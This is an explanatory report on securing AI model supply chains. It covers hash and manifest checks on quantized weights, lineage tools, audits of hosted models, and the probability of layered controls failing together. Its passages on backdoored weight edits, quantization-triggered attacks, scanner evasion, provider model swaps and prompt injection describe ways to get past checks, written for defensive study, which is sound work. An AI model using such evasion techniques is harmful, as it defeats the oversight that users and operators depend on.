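If honest rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier might try to tell rounding differences from tampering by the size of the changes. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An honest rebuild with a different arithmetic setting changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by about 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a weight's 4-bit code by one step typically moved the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far.

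Counting the large changes therefore reliably detected crude, randomly placed edits to as few as 0.02% of the weights when the verifier knew which two environments to compare. A verifier who had to allow for five different pairs of environments could miss edits to nearly 0.2% of the weights, or about two million.

A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. The researchers edited only the weights for a single word and kept every change below the method's threshold for a large change. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistics detected the edits. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. An exact comparison of hashes would have detected it.

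### A signed record of the conversion

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest that ties the output to all of its inputs, because a signature on the quantized file alone would only identify the volunteer who converted it.

| Entry | What it tells a rebuilder |
|---|---|
| Hash of the source weights | Which model to start from |
| Recipe | How precisely to store each part |
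| Hash of the importance matrix | Which calibration file to use |
| Software environment | Which release, compiler settings and processor type to use |
| Tokenizer, prompt template and other settings | What to include besides the weights |
| Hash of the output | Which file the rebuild should match |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and publish signed reports in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The company could read these reports without rebuilding anything itself. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a tampered copy, as long as honest rebuilds always give the same file.

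Checking a random sample of the file would save less work than it seems. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million of the large blocks that a verifier would sample. If an attacker had altered 100 of them, the verifier would have to check about 800,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. The verifier would also normally have to download all the source weights to confirm that the inputs are genuine.

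Some attacks would survive even a complete manifest and an exact match. An attacker can prepare source weights that behave well at full precision but become harmful when someone quantizes them honestly. Liu and Tsai cite *Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper that demonstrated this against GGUF. They ran its code on a small model without getting a working attack, so it may take some skill. If the attack worked, a rebuild would reproduce the harmful copy exactly. The volunteer could also choose a harmful importance matrix or prompt template. The manifest would identify which one he used, but somebody would still have to judge whether it was harmful.

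Tests on the full-precision weights would miss an attack that quantization activates, which is another reason for the company to test the quantized copy.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Most existing files have no such manifest, but their weights contain clues about their ancestry. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, a free tool released in April 2026, estimates whether two models share an origin. It can also compare one model with a database of about 150 base models.

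The tool works in two stages. It first compares the models' architectures, meaning their layouts and dimensions. If these don't settle the matter, it compares five features of the weights:

- how the numerical representations of different tokens relate to one another
- how large those representations are
- the weights of the small layers that keep signals within a steady range
- how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer
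- how closely the weights of corresponding layers match.

Fine-tuning usually preserves much of this pattern, but separately trained models should differ. The tool combines the five comparisons into a score between 0 and 1.

Cisco tested its model-lineage toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and counted a score of 0.70 or more as a match. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the toolkit's accuracy was 96.4%, its precision 98.1% and its recall 94.6%. These figures imply that it missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized derivative.

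Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. That could explain why the tool missed relatives, but it doesn't obviously explain the false match. Cisco also used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each feature should count. If the four errors come from those same pairs, the tool would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. One false match in 56 is too little data to estimate the error rate precisely, but at that rate, comparing a model with 100 unrelated ones would give about two false matches.

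The tool also counts a sufficiently close architecture match as a "Confirmed Match" before comparing the weights. This is a weakness because two developers can use the same architecture but train their models separately, and an attacker can copy a configuration file. In a serious investigation, the company should look at the five weight comparisons rather than rely on the verdict. Cisco describes the results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

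The tool could help the company find out whether the volunteer had uploaded an entirely different model. It could also help an organisation list the models that may have inherited a known flaw. But a backdoored copy of the company's model is still derived from that model, so a high score can't rule out tampering.

### Checking a model on someone else's servers

If the company used a remote service instead, it would have no file to hash or compare. The provider could save money by switching to a smaller model or a more heavily quantized copy, and the published test results would no longer apply to the model answering the company's letters.

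*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a way to audit such a provider. The audit requires the provider's cooperation.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to offer.
2. For every answer, the provider records the scores that the running model gave to possible next tokens. It sends the user a hash that fixes this record.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. After receiving each answer, the auditor asks the provider to prove it.
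4. The provider runs the request through the full-precision model, making it choose the same tokens as before. It then proves how far the recorded scores were from the recomputed ones.

Rounding alone produces small differences and very few large ones. For Llama 3 70B in normal 16-bit operation, the difference exceeded the researchers' threshold of 0.1 at 0.017% of steps, compared with 1.7% for an 8-bit version and 11% for a much smaller Llama model. An answer counts as suspicious if too many of its steps show large differences.

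The chance of flagging a single dishonest answer was 42% to 99% when the provider had substituted a smaller model. For 8-bit copies, the chance was only 1.3% to 10.3%, so the method relies on many audits. Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day, flags 1% of the dishonest ones and rejects the provider after more than three flags, the chance of catching the provider is about 35% on any given day, and detection is almost certain over a month.

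The method is much weaker against occasional quantization. If the provider used the 8-bit copy for only 1% of requests, the same rule would detect the swap less than 1% of the time over a month. A provider that swapped models for only one targeted customer could also escape detection. The researchers don't claim to cover attackers who aren't trying to save or make money.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues estimate it at below one in 100,000 honest answers, but they tested only thousands of answers and saw no false alarms, so they extrapolated by fitting a statistical model to the rare large differences. By the rule of three, 3,000 honest answers without a false alarm would show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. At 0.1%, an honest provider would fail on about 35% of days, as often as the cheating provider in the example.

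Recording the scores reduced the service's speed by at most 1%. Proving an answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, which is practical only because the auditor checks so few answers. The prototype produced its proofs in secure hardware built into an ordinary processor, although the researchers advertise auditing without trusted hardware. It needs no secure GPUs, but an auditor would still have to trust the processor's maker. Cryptographic proofs could replace that hardware but would require much more computation.

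## How strong are several partial controls together?

Suppose the fine-tuning firm in the letter-sorting example has its letters audited, its training replayed by an outsider, its finished model evaluated and its release signed. The company downloading the model wants to know the chance that an attack gets past all four controls. To calculate it, the company has to know which controls work against the same attack and which protect different points in the supply chain.

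### Backups and chains

Two controls back each other up if either could stop the same attack. For example, if an audit fails to find poisoned letters in the training data, an evaluation might still reveal the behaviour they caused. The attack succeeds only if every control facing it misses it, which is called a joint miss. If the audit misses with probability 0.6 and the evaluation with probability 0.8, and the misses are independent, the probability of a joint miss is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Real controls often aren't independent, but Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves that the joint miss probability cannot exceed the smallest individual miss probability, which is 0.6 here.

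In theory, several weaker safeguards can together be much more reliable than one stronger safeguard. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and any one of them is enough to prevent harm, they all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

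Claims work differently, because all of them have to be true. The company's claim about its model had four parts, covering the data, the training, the tests and the running copy. If each part is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If they aren't independent, the probability is still at least 80%, because the chance that at least one part is false is no more than the sum of the four 5% chances. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) calculates the same kind of lower bound for an imaginary caregiver robot. The robot's three safety claims hold with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%, so the probability that all three hold is at least 77%, compared with 79% if they are independent.

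Confidence in the full claim falls quickly as the number of claims it depends on grows. Counting data and training separately for the original developer and the fine-tuning firm gives six claims. If each is 95% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is about 74% if they are independent, and at least 70% in any case. The company also can't be more confident in the full claim than in any one of the six. If it is only 60% sure that the original developer's data were acceptable, it can be at most 60% sure of the full claim, however good the rest of its evidence is.

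### One row for each threat

A coverage table keeps these two structures separate. It has a row for each threat and a column for each control, and each cell gives the probability that the control misses the threat. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes that misses within a row are independent.

| Threat | Data audit | Replay | Evaluation | Signature | Joint miss |
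|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Tampering in training | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Alteration after release | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

A 1 means that the control can't detect the threat at all. For example, neither a replay nor a signature check can detect that a model was trained on poisoned data. If somebody alters the file after release, the audit and the replay don't help, because both examined earlier files.

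Evaluation is the only control with some chance against each of the three threats, though the chance is small. The 0.8 in the bottom row assumes that the company tests the copy it downloaded. If the company relied on the firm's own test report instead, that cell would be 1. The signature's 0.02 allows for stolen accounts and for staff who skip the check.

Chemical engineers use a similar method, called layers of protection analysis, to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. According to *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, they apply it to one scenario at a time, meaning one pair of cause and consequence. *Layers of protection analysis*, by the process-safety consultancy Primatech, explains that a safeguard counts only if it is effective against that scenario, independent of the other safeguards and auditable. It adds that the same safeguard may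 count for one scenario but not for another. The coverage table therefore needs a separate row for each scenario.

To get one figure for the whole table, the company has to estimate how common each threat is. Suppose 30 out of 100 attacks use poisoned data, 20 tamper with training and 50 alter the file after release. The expected number that get through is 30 × 0.48 + 20 × 0.08 + 50 × 0.016 = 14.4 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 16.8, so the overall miss probability is 0.168. Poisoned data accounts for 86% of the successful attacks but only 30% of the attempts.

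No attack in the table faces more than two controls that could detect it, so the four controls are not all backups against a single attack. Multiplying the best figure in each column treats them as if they were, and gives 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.00096, or fewer than one attack in 1,000 getting through. That estimate is 175 times too low.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives a comparable table for an insurer's chatbot, also with illustrative numbers. One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions for the model to follow. If the attacker types them directly into the chat, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on incoming messages catches 70%, and a filter on the answers catches 50%. Together, the three controls let through 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of these attacks.

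The same three layers let through 42% of injections hidden in a document that the chatbot looks up, because the incoming filter doesn't check the document. To reduce that to 4.2%, the designers have to add a separate model that reads outside documents and has no permissions of its own. All three layers let through every request for a file that the user has no right to see, and only access control on the documents stops these requests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues, without giving numbers, that later guardrails can't fully undo poisoning at an earlier stage.

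### When the attacker chooses the row

The figure of 0.168 depends on attackers choosing among the rows in fixed proportions. An informed attacker would choose poisoned data, where the joint miss probability is 0.48, nearly three times as high. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes this imbalance as a contest in which the defender must secure every weak point and the attacker needs only one.

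This also changes which controls are worth paying for. The next table removes one control at a time from the illustrative example.

| Control removed | Miss probability with the fixed mix | Miss probability if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.48 |
| Data audit | 0.264 | 0.80 |
| Replay | 0.312 | 0.80 |
| Evaluation | 0.210 | 0.60 |
| Signature | 0.560 | 0.80 |

With the fixed mix, the signature looks like the most valuable control because half of the attacks are alterations after release. If the attacker chooses the attack, dropping the audit, the replay or the signature is equally bad, since each omission leaves a kind of attack that only evaluation covers. Improving protection against a kind of attack that is already well covered does nothing to stop him. Halving the signature's miss probability to 0.01 would lower the fixed-mix figure slightly, to 0.164, but he would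 still choose poisoned data and succeed 48% of the time.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) explains why fixed attack probabilities go wrong even when unbiased experts estimate them. Attackers can react to the estimates, or learn things that the experts don't know. In one example, an attacker can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or to 200,000 for both.

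Splitting the defence can save more lives than defending only against B, even when B is the attacker's better bet. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he chooses B 60% of the time and falls back on A when he learns that B would fail. Splitting the defence then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending only against B. If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case.

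They also claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can research both plans, but in their example this research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%. The attacker now attacks only if at least one plan would work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72% and every attack succeeds.

Attackers on AI supply chains can do a lot of this research. If the company uses a public scanner to look for backdoors, an attacker can run the same scanner on his own model and rework the backdoor until the scanner no longer detects it. The probability that the evaluation misses the backdoor is then close to 1, so the probability that all the controls miss poisoned data rises from 0.48 to about 0.6. The company can limit this by keeping some of its tests secret.

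An attacker can also choose the subtlest attack within a row. The table's 0.48 is for a typical poisoning, and some are much harder to detect. In the earlier examples, an auditor reading 10,000 random documents and a tester trying 3,000 random letters would both almost certainly have missed the attack. With only those two controls, the probability that both miss it would be about 0.98. The worst row in a table therefore covers only the attacks that somebody thought to list, and others may be harder to detect.

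Attackers can also change plans partway through an attack. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) models an attacker who tries one obstacle, sees whether he succeeds and then decides what to try next. In the model, the prize loses value over time, and defenders try to slow the attacker down.

In one of their examples, an attacker can take a slow route that always works or get past one obstacle to reach 20 quick but unreliable options. An attacker who counts the obstacle again for each option takes the slow route and earns 0.082 on average. One who understands that he has to pass it only once earns 0.177. A defender who planned for the first attacker would underestimate the second's average earnings by more than half. In the supply chain, a publisher's account is a shared obstacle, because a thief who takes it over can try several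 attacks from there.

### Cost and deterrence

A rational attacker also compares the cost of an attack with the value of success multiplied by the joint miss probability. The table shows this comparison for two attackers, one who would gain $1 million from a successful attack and one who would gain $20 million. The costs are again invented.

| Attack | Cost | Expected profit, $1 million prize | Expected profit, $20 million prize |
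|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | $50,000 | $430,000 | $9,550,000 |
| Tampering in training | $300,000 | −$220,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Alteration after release | $20,000 | −$4,000 | $300,000 |

The replay and the signature already deter the smaller attacker from the attacks they guard against, because he would expect to lose money on them. The company could deter him completely by bringing the joint miss for poisoned data below 0.05. The same controls wouldn't deter the richer attacker from any of the three attacks. The chance of punishment also discourages attacks, and a public log of signatures may increase that chance by making an attack easier to trace. Brown and Cox point out that deterrence has no equivalent in the analysis of machine failures, since machines can't be deterred.

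An attacker who replaces one file on a model hub may reach 50 companies with the effort of a single attack. If each company has the controls in the example and misses are independent across companies, the chance that at least one loads the altered file is 1 − 0.984⁵⁰, or about 55%.

Patience has a similar effect. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success is high. If the company set its signature check to only issue warnings for a week, and staff ignored them, the joint miss for altered files would rise from 0.016 to 0.8 that week. The average over the year would be about 0.03, but an attacker who waited for that week would have a 0.8 chance of getting an altered file through.

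### Do more layers stop a capable attacker?

The usual advice is to add more layers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests defence in depth, which means using multiple independent and overlapping layers so that if one fails, others still work.

OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, questions whether defense in depth works against an intelligent adversary, who can look for the hole in each layer. He argues that no number of consumer-grade firewalls and antivirus programs would stop a state-backed attacker with access to unknown software flaws, and that one highly secure layer would be better. Extra layers also make a system harder to understand and can create new openings for attack. Primatech similarly warns that unnecessary safeguards in chemical plants draw attention away from the critical ones and may introduce new hazards.

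OscarD also argues in favour of layers, since even a weak one may delay an attacker, make the attack take more resources or alert the defenders. Using several layers also hedges against an undiscovered flaw in one that everyone thought was secure. A commenter on his post objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because no barrier is perfect, which does not justify building weak ones. OscarD replied that limited resources still force a choice between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

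The coverage table supports part of his case. It would take 18 independent controls, each with a miss probability of 0.8, to match the signature's 0.02. Even 18 would be useless against an attacker who could get past each of them every time. But the signature is strong only against altered files, and nobody has a comparably strong control for poisoned data. For that threat, the company has to combine an audit with an evaluation and accept that they may not stop the best attackers. Where a strong control exists, it makes sense to install it before adding several weaker ones.

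### From a clean result to a probability

So far the calculation has given the chance that an attacked model passes. The company needs to know the chance that a model has been attacked, given that it passed. Bayes' rule connects the two, but it also requires the chance of an attack before any checks (the prior) and the rate at which clean models pass.

Suppose 1% of models carry one of the three attacks in the fixed mix, and 90% of clean models pass every check. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 are compromised and 99,000 are clean.

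- Of the compromised models, 16.8% pass, which is 168.
- Of the clean models, 90% pass, which is 89,100.

The total is 89,268, so the chance that a passing model is compromised is 168 / 89,268, or about 0.19%. Passing the checks has reduced the company's estimate of the risk from one in 100 to about one in 530. Most of the remaining risk comes from poisoned data, which affects 144 of the 168 compromised models.

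If all the attackers chose poisoned data, 480 compromised models would pass, and the chance that a passing model was compromised would be 0.54%. If the company used the mistaken figure of 0.00096, it would calculate a chance of 0.001% and believe its model was far safer than the evidence supports.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior probability of compromise. If one model in ten were compromised, a model that passed every check would still have a 2% chance of being compromised. The calculation covers only the threats in the table. It also assumes the table's numbers are correct, which is a separate source of doubt.

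### How false alarms accumulate

The assumption that 90% of clean models pass means that four independent controls would each have a false-alarm rate of about 2.6%, because 0.974⁴ is 0.90. At 5% each, only 81% of clean models would pass. Each additional control can add false alarms, even when it cannot detect the threats a model faces.

In the example, 10,732 of the 100,000 models fail at least one check. Only 832 of these are compromised, or about one in 13. Suppose the company adds a fifth control that catches one in ten of the remaining attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would catch about 17 more compromised models and flag another 4,455 clean ones, or about 260 false alarms for each extra catch.

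*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) studies the same trade-off with simulated intrusion detectors. Each of three detectors wrongly flags 5% of harmless events. Together, they flag 14.3% of harmless events and catch 98.4% of attacks. The researchers then add a human analyst who recognises 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If the analyst reviews every alert, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.7%, but the detection rate falls to 88.5%.

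Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that reviewing every alert isn't the best policy for detection. Their simulation assumes that 2% of events are attacks, so in 10,000 events the analyst would remove about 1,330 false alarms and wrongly dismiss about 20 attacks. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an attack does. The conclusion also assumes, as they acknowledge, that software correctly handles every alert the analyst doesn't see. Human review looks much better if the alternative is a long list of alerts that nobody reads.

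False alarms already affect model hubs. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face shows warnings for harmless Keras-format models that contain Lambda layers (small pieces of custom code). The paper suggests that users who see many such warnings may stop taking them seriously. If that happened in the letter-sorting company, the warnings would continue but the miss probability would rise.

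### Where real miss probabilities could come from

The best measurements are for malicious code hidden in model files, a threat that isn't in the coverage table. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) tests ModelShield, which watches what a model file does when it runs, on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. ModelShield caught 47 of the malicious files and raised no false alarms. PickleScan, an older tool that inspects files without running them, caught all but five of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 16 harmless ones. Another tool wrongly flagged 91 harmless files.

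ModelShield's miss probability depends on which files the testers count as attacks. It missed 37 of 84 files, a miss probability of 0.44. But the researchers found that one of the 37 contained nothing malicious, two depended on a missing file and 23 did nothing harmful when run. Excluding those 26 lowers the miss probability to 11 out of 58, or 0.19.

The strength of partial controls also depends on how the attacker behaves. PickleScan missed about 6% of a fixed collection, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* found that the version running on Hugging Face detected none of the researchers' own test attacks. When they uploaded one malicious pickle file under several names, the scanner flagged it if the name ended in ".pkl" or ".pt" but treated it as harmless if the name ended in ".json" or ".keras", so an attacker could have evaded the scanner by renaming the file.

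Larger collections would make the estimates more precise. *DITTO* (2026) introduces a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. By the rule of three, a scanner that caught all 92 malicious models could still have a miss probability of about 3%. Those models also represent known kinds of attack, so the result wouldn't apply to new kinds.

The cells in the coverage table have much less evidence behind them:

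- **Data audit.** The chance of drawing a poisoned document at random is easy to calculate, but nobody has measured how often auditors recognise one.
- **Replay.** ReplayAudit's perfect record over nine trials is consistent with a miss probability anywhere from 0 to about 0.28. The table's 0.1 is plausible but unproven.
- **Evaluation.** The BadBone results apply only to image models, and there is no general figure for language models.
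- **Signature.** Breaking the cryptography is extremely unlikely, so the real miss probability comes from stolen accounts and skipped checks. Nobody seems to have measured how often users of AI models skip the check.

The proportions of different attacks and the 1% prior are also guesses. Known incidents are poor evidence for either, because the most successful attacks go undiscovered.

Eslamimehr treats miss probabilities as quantities to measure, and the most direct way to measure them would be to plant attacks. A firm could ask an outside team to poison, tamper with or replace test models, then put each one through all the controls. The share that gets past every control would give the joint miss for each row without assuming that the controls are independent. About 100 planted attacks would be enough to estimate a joint miss near 0.48 to within 10 percentage points. To show that the joint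 miss for altered files is below 0.02, the firm would need to plant 150 attacks and catch them all. The team should be free to change its methods after each failed attack, as a real attacker would.

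## How much protection is lost when failures are correlated?

Multiplying two controls' miss probabilities gives the chance that an attack gets past both only if the controls miss independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more or less likely. Controls that tend to miss the same attacks let more through than the multiplication predicts. The size of the difference depends on how good the controls are and why they fail together.

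### What two miss probabilities leave open

Suppose two controls each miss 10 of every 100 attacks. If they miss independently, the second control misses one of the ten attacks that got past the first, so 1% of attacks get past both. But the second control might catch all ten, so that 0% get past both, or miss all ten, so that 10% do. Without knowing how the misses are related, the company can only say that between 0% and 10% of attacks get past both controls.

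For any two controls with miss probabilities *p* and *q*, Eslamimehr's upper limit on the probability that both miss an attack is the smaller of *p* and *q*. The lower limit is *p* + *q* − 1, or zero if that is negative, because two controls that each miss most attacks must miss some of the same ones.

A correlation coefficient, *r*, places the joint miss within this range. It is 0 if the controls miss independently and 1 if they always miss together. For two controls with the same miss probability *p*,

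joint miss = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, the probability that both controls miss is 0.01 + 0.027, or 3.7%. The next table shows the same calculation for weaker and stronger pairs.

| Each control misses | Joint miss if independent | With a correlation of 0.3 | If they always miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 32.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.31% | 1% |

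Correlation between failures increases missed attacks most, relative to independence, when the controls are good. If two controls each miss half of all attacks, a correlation of 0.3 lets through 1.3 times as many attacks as independent failures would, but if each misses 1%, it lets through 31 times as many. In the letter-sorting company's illustrative coverage table, where no attack faces two strong controls, the overall miss probability of 0.168 could fall to 0.12 or rise to 0.21 at most, whatever the correlations within each row.

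A company can detect a correlation by planting attacks, but it needs a few hundred of them. Out of 300 attacks, two controls that each miss 10% would both miss about three if their failures were independent and about 11 if their failures had a correlation of 0.3. With only 30 attacks, the expected number that both miss would be 0.3 or 1.1, and the company could hardly tell whether the failures were correlated.

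### One event that disables several controls

Controls may fail together because a single event disables all of them. Suppose two controls run on the same server, and in 5% of attacks the attacker has taken over that server and switched both off. Each control still misses 10% of all attacks, including that 5%.

1. The shared event accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points in each control's miss probability.
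2. Without the event, which is 95% of the time, each control misses with probability 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053.
3. The chance that the event doesn't happen and both controls miss anyway is 0.95 × 0.053², or about 0.003.
4. Adding the 5% for the event itself gives a joint miss of about 5.3%.

Adding a third control on the same server, with the same miss probability, lowers the chance that all the controls miss an attack only to about 5.0%. More controls on that server could never bring it below 5%, because the event would disable them too. If the third control instead ran elsewhere and missed 10% of attacks independently of the other two, the chance that all three miss would fall to about 0.5%.

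Reliability engineers use a version of this calculation for machinery, and call the share of a component's failure probability that comes from common causes its beta factor. In the example, beta is 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. If each control misses with probability *p*, the probability that two controls both miss is roughly beta × *p*, for the shared event, plus ((1 − beta) × *p*)², for separate failures at the same time. The table gives the results for *p* = 0.10.

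| Beta | Two controls | Three controls | Ten controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | One in ten billion |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is relevant to Dung and Mai's comparison of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time with one that fails 1% of the time. They point out that if the ten are perfectly correlated, the chance of failure stays at 10%. A beta of only 0.1 would cancel the advantage of having ten techniques, because they would then fail together 1% of the time, as often as the single better one.

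The beta factor is harder to use for supply-chain controls than for machinery. Engineers can estimate beta for pumps or valves from records of past failures, but nobody has comparable records for data audits or training replays. Machinery also fails by accident, whereas an attacker who knows that two controls share a server will try to take over that server. If the attacker can do so at will, the probability that both controls miss the attack is 100%.

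### Attacks that every control finds hard

Controls can also fail together without any shared event, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analyzed this effect for N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority's answer. They defined an input's difficulty as the share of programmers whose programs would fail on it.

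The same idea applies to attacks. Suppose two controls each miss 2% of ordinary attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 82% of subtle attacks, which make up the other 10%. The two controls err independently on any particular attack.

- One control misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10 of all attacks.
- Both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068 of all attacks.

The joint miss rate is therefore 6.8%, rather than the 1% (10% squared) expected if the failures were independent. Subtle attacks account for 82% of the first control's misses, so most of the attacks that reach the second control are of a kind it also tends to miss.

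In general, the probability that both controls miss an attack equals the square of the average miss probability plus the variance of the miss probability across attacks. In the example, that is 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676. Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs fail independently only if all the inputs that occur in use are equally likely to make a program fail. They illustrated this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

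Low failure rates don't make programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on only two inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programmers' programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would push the failure rate below one in a billion, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes 17.

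Those numbers don't apply directly to supply-chain controls, because a voting system fails once most of its programs fail, while a single alarm is enough to stop a model. Eckhardt and Lee also found that extra programs make voting worse on inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong. Extra controls can't raise the joint miss in this way, but they add false alarms and may add little protection. In the example with subtle attacks, a third control would lower the joint miss from 6.8% to 5.5%, and ten controls would lower it only to 1.4%.

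The variance formula applies here too. Poisoned data is a likely case, because well-written poison with a rare trigger is hard for both auditors and testers to detect. But Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random in fixed proportions, while attackers choose their inputs. An attacker who knows which attacks are subtle would use only those, and 0.82², or 67%, of them would get past both controls.

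### Controls with opposite strengths

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all programmers find the same inputs difficult. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, so that an input could be hard for one method and easy for another. According to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they showed that programs written by deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

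The probability that two controls both miss an attack (the joint miss) is the product of their average miss probabilities plus the covariance of their miss probabilities across attacks. The covariance is positive if the attacks that one control is more likely to miss tend to be those the other is also more likely to miss, and negative if the other is less likely to miss them. Suppose two kinds of attack are equally common, and control A misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, or 10% on average. The table pairs control A with three possible second controls.

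| Partner | Misses, first kind | Misses, second kind | Average | Joint miss with A | Joint miss if the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths | 2% | 18% | 10% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Opposite strengths | 18% | 2% | 10% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Opposite but weaker | 38% | 2% | 20% | 0.56% | 0.76% |

The partner with opposite strengths brings the probability that both controls miss an attack well below the 1% expected from independence. Both kinds of attack also get through equally often, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over the other. Even the weaker partner, which misses twice as many attacks on average, is a better addition than another control with A's strengths. The company therefore shouldn't choose a second control by its average miss probability alone.

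Data audits may catch some faults that evaluations miss, and vice versa. A tester can easily expose the clerks' bias against poor English, which an audit would miss, while a search of the data might reveal a rare trigger phrase that tests would miss. Nobody has measured whether such differences outweigh the attacks that are hard to detect with either method.

Ghanem proposes measuring this with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failures divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. It is 1 for independent failures. In the earlier examples, it would be 3.7 for the correlation of 0.3, 6.8 for the subtle attacks and 0.36 for the opposite strengths.

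Ghanem focuses mainly on AI models that write software and other AI models that check it. In that case, the ratio is how often the checker misses the writer's own flaws, divided by how often it misses flaws that somebody planted separately. If it misses 30% of the writer's flaws but only 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. The company could run this test if it used one AI model to write the script around its letter-sorter and another to review it. Ghanem expects models with overlapping training data to share blind spots when they build, defend and test software, but calls this a hypothesis because nobody has measured it across all three roles.

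### Separately written programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to analyse radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another.

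Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But up to eight programs failed on the same case. If eight programs each failed independently in one case in 1,000, all eight would fail together in about one case in a trillion trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though in a passage quoted by Ganssle they limited this conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed". The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

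*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages produced 69 programs from the original specification, and 48 passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed in the million cases that followed. Two or more programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

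Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs, from different agents and in different languages, instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed in exactly the same cases.

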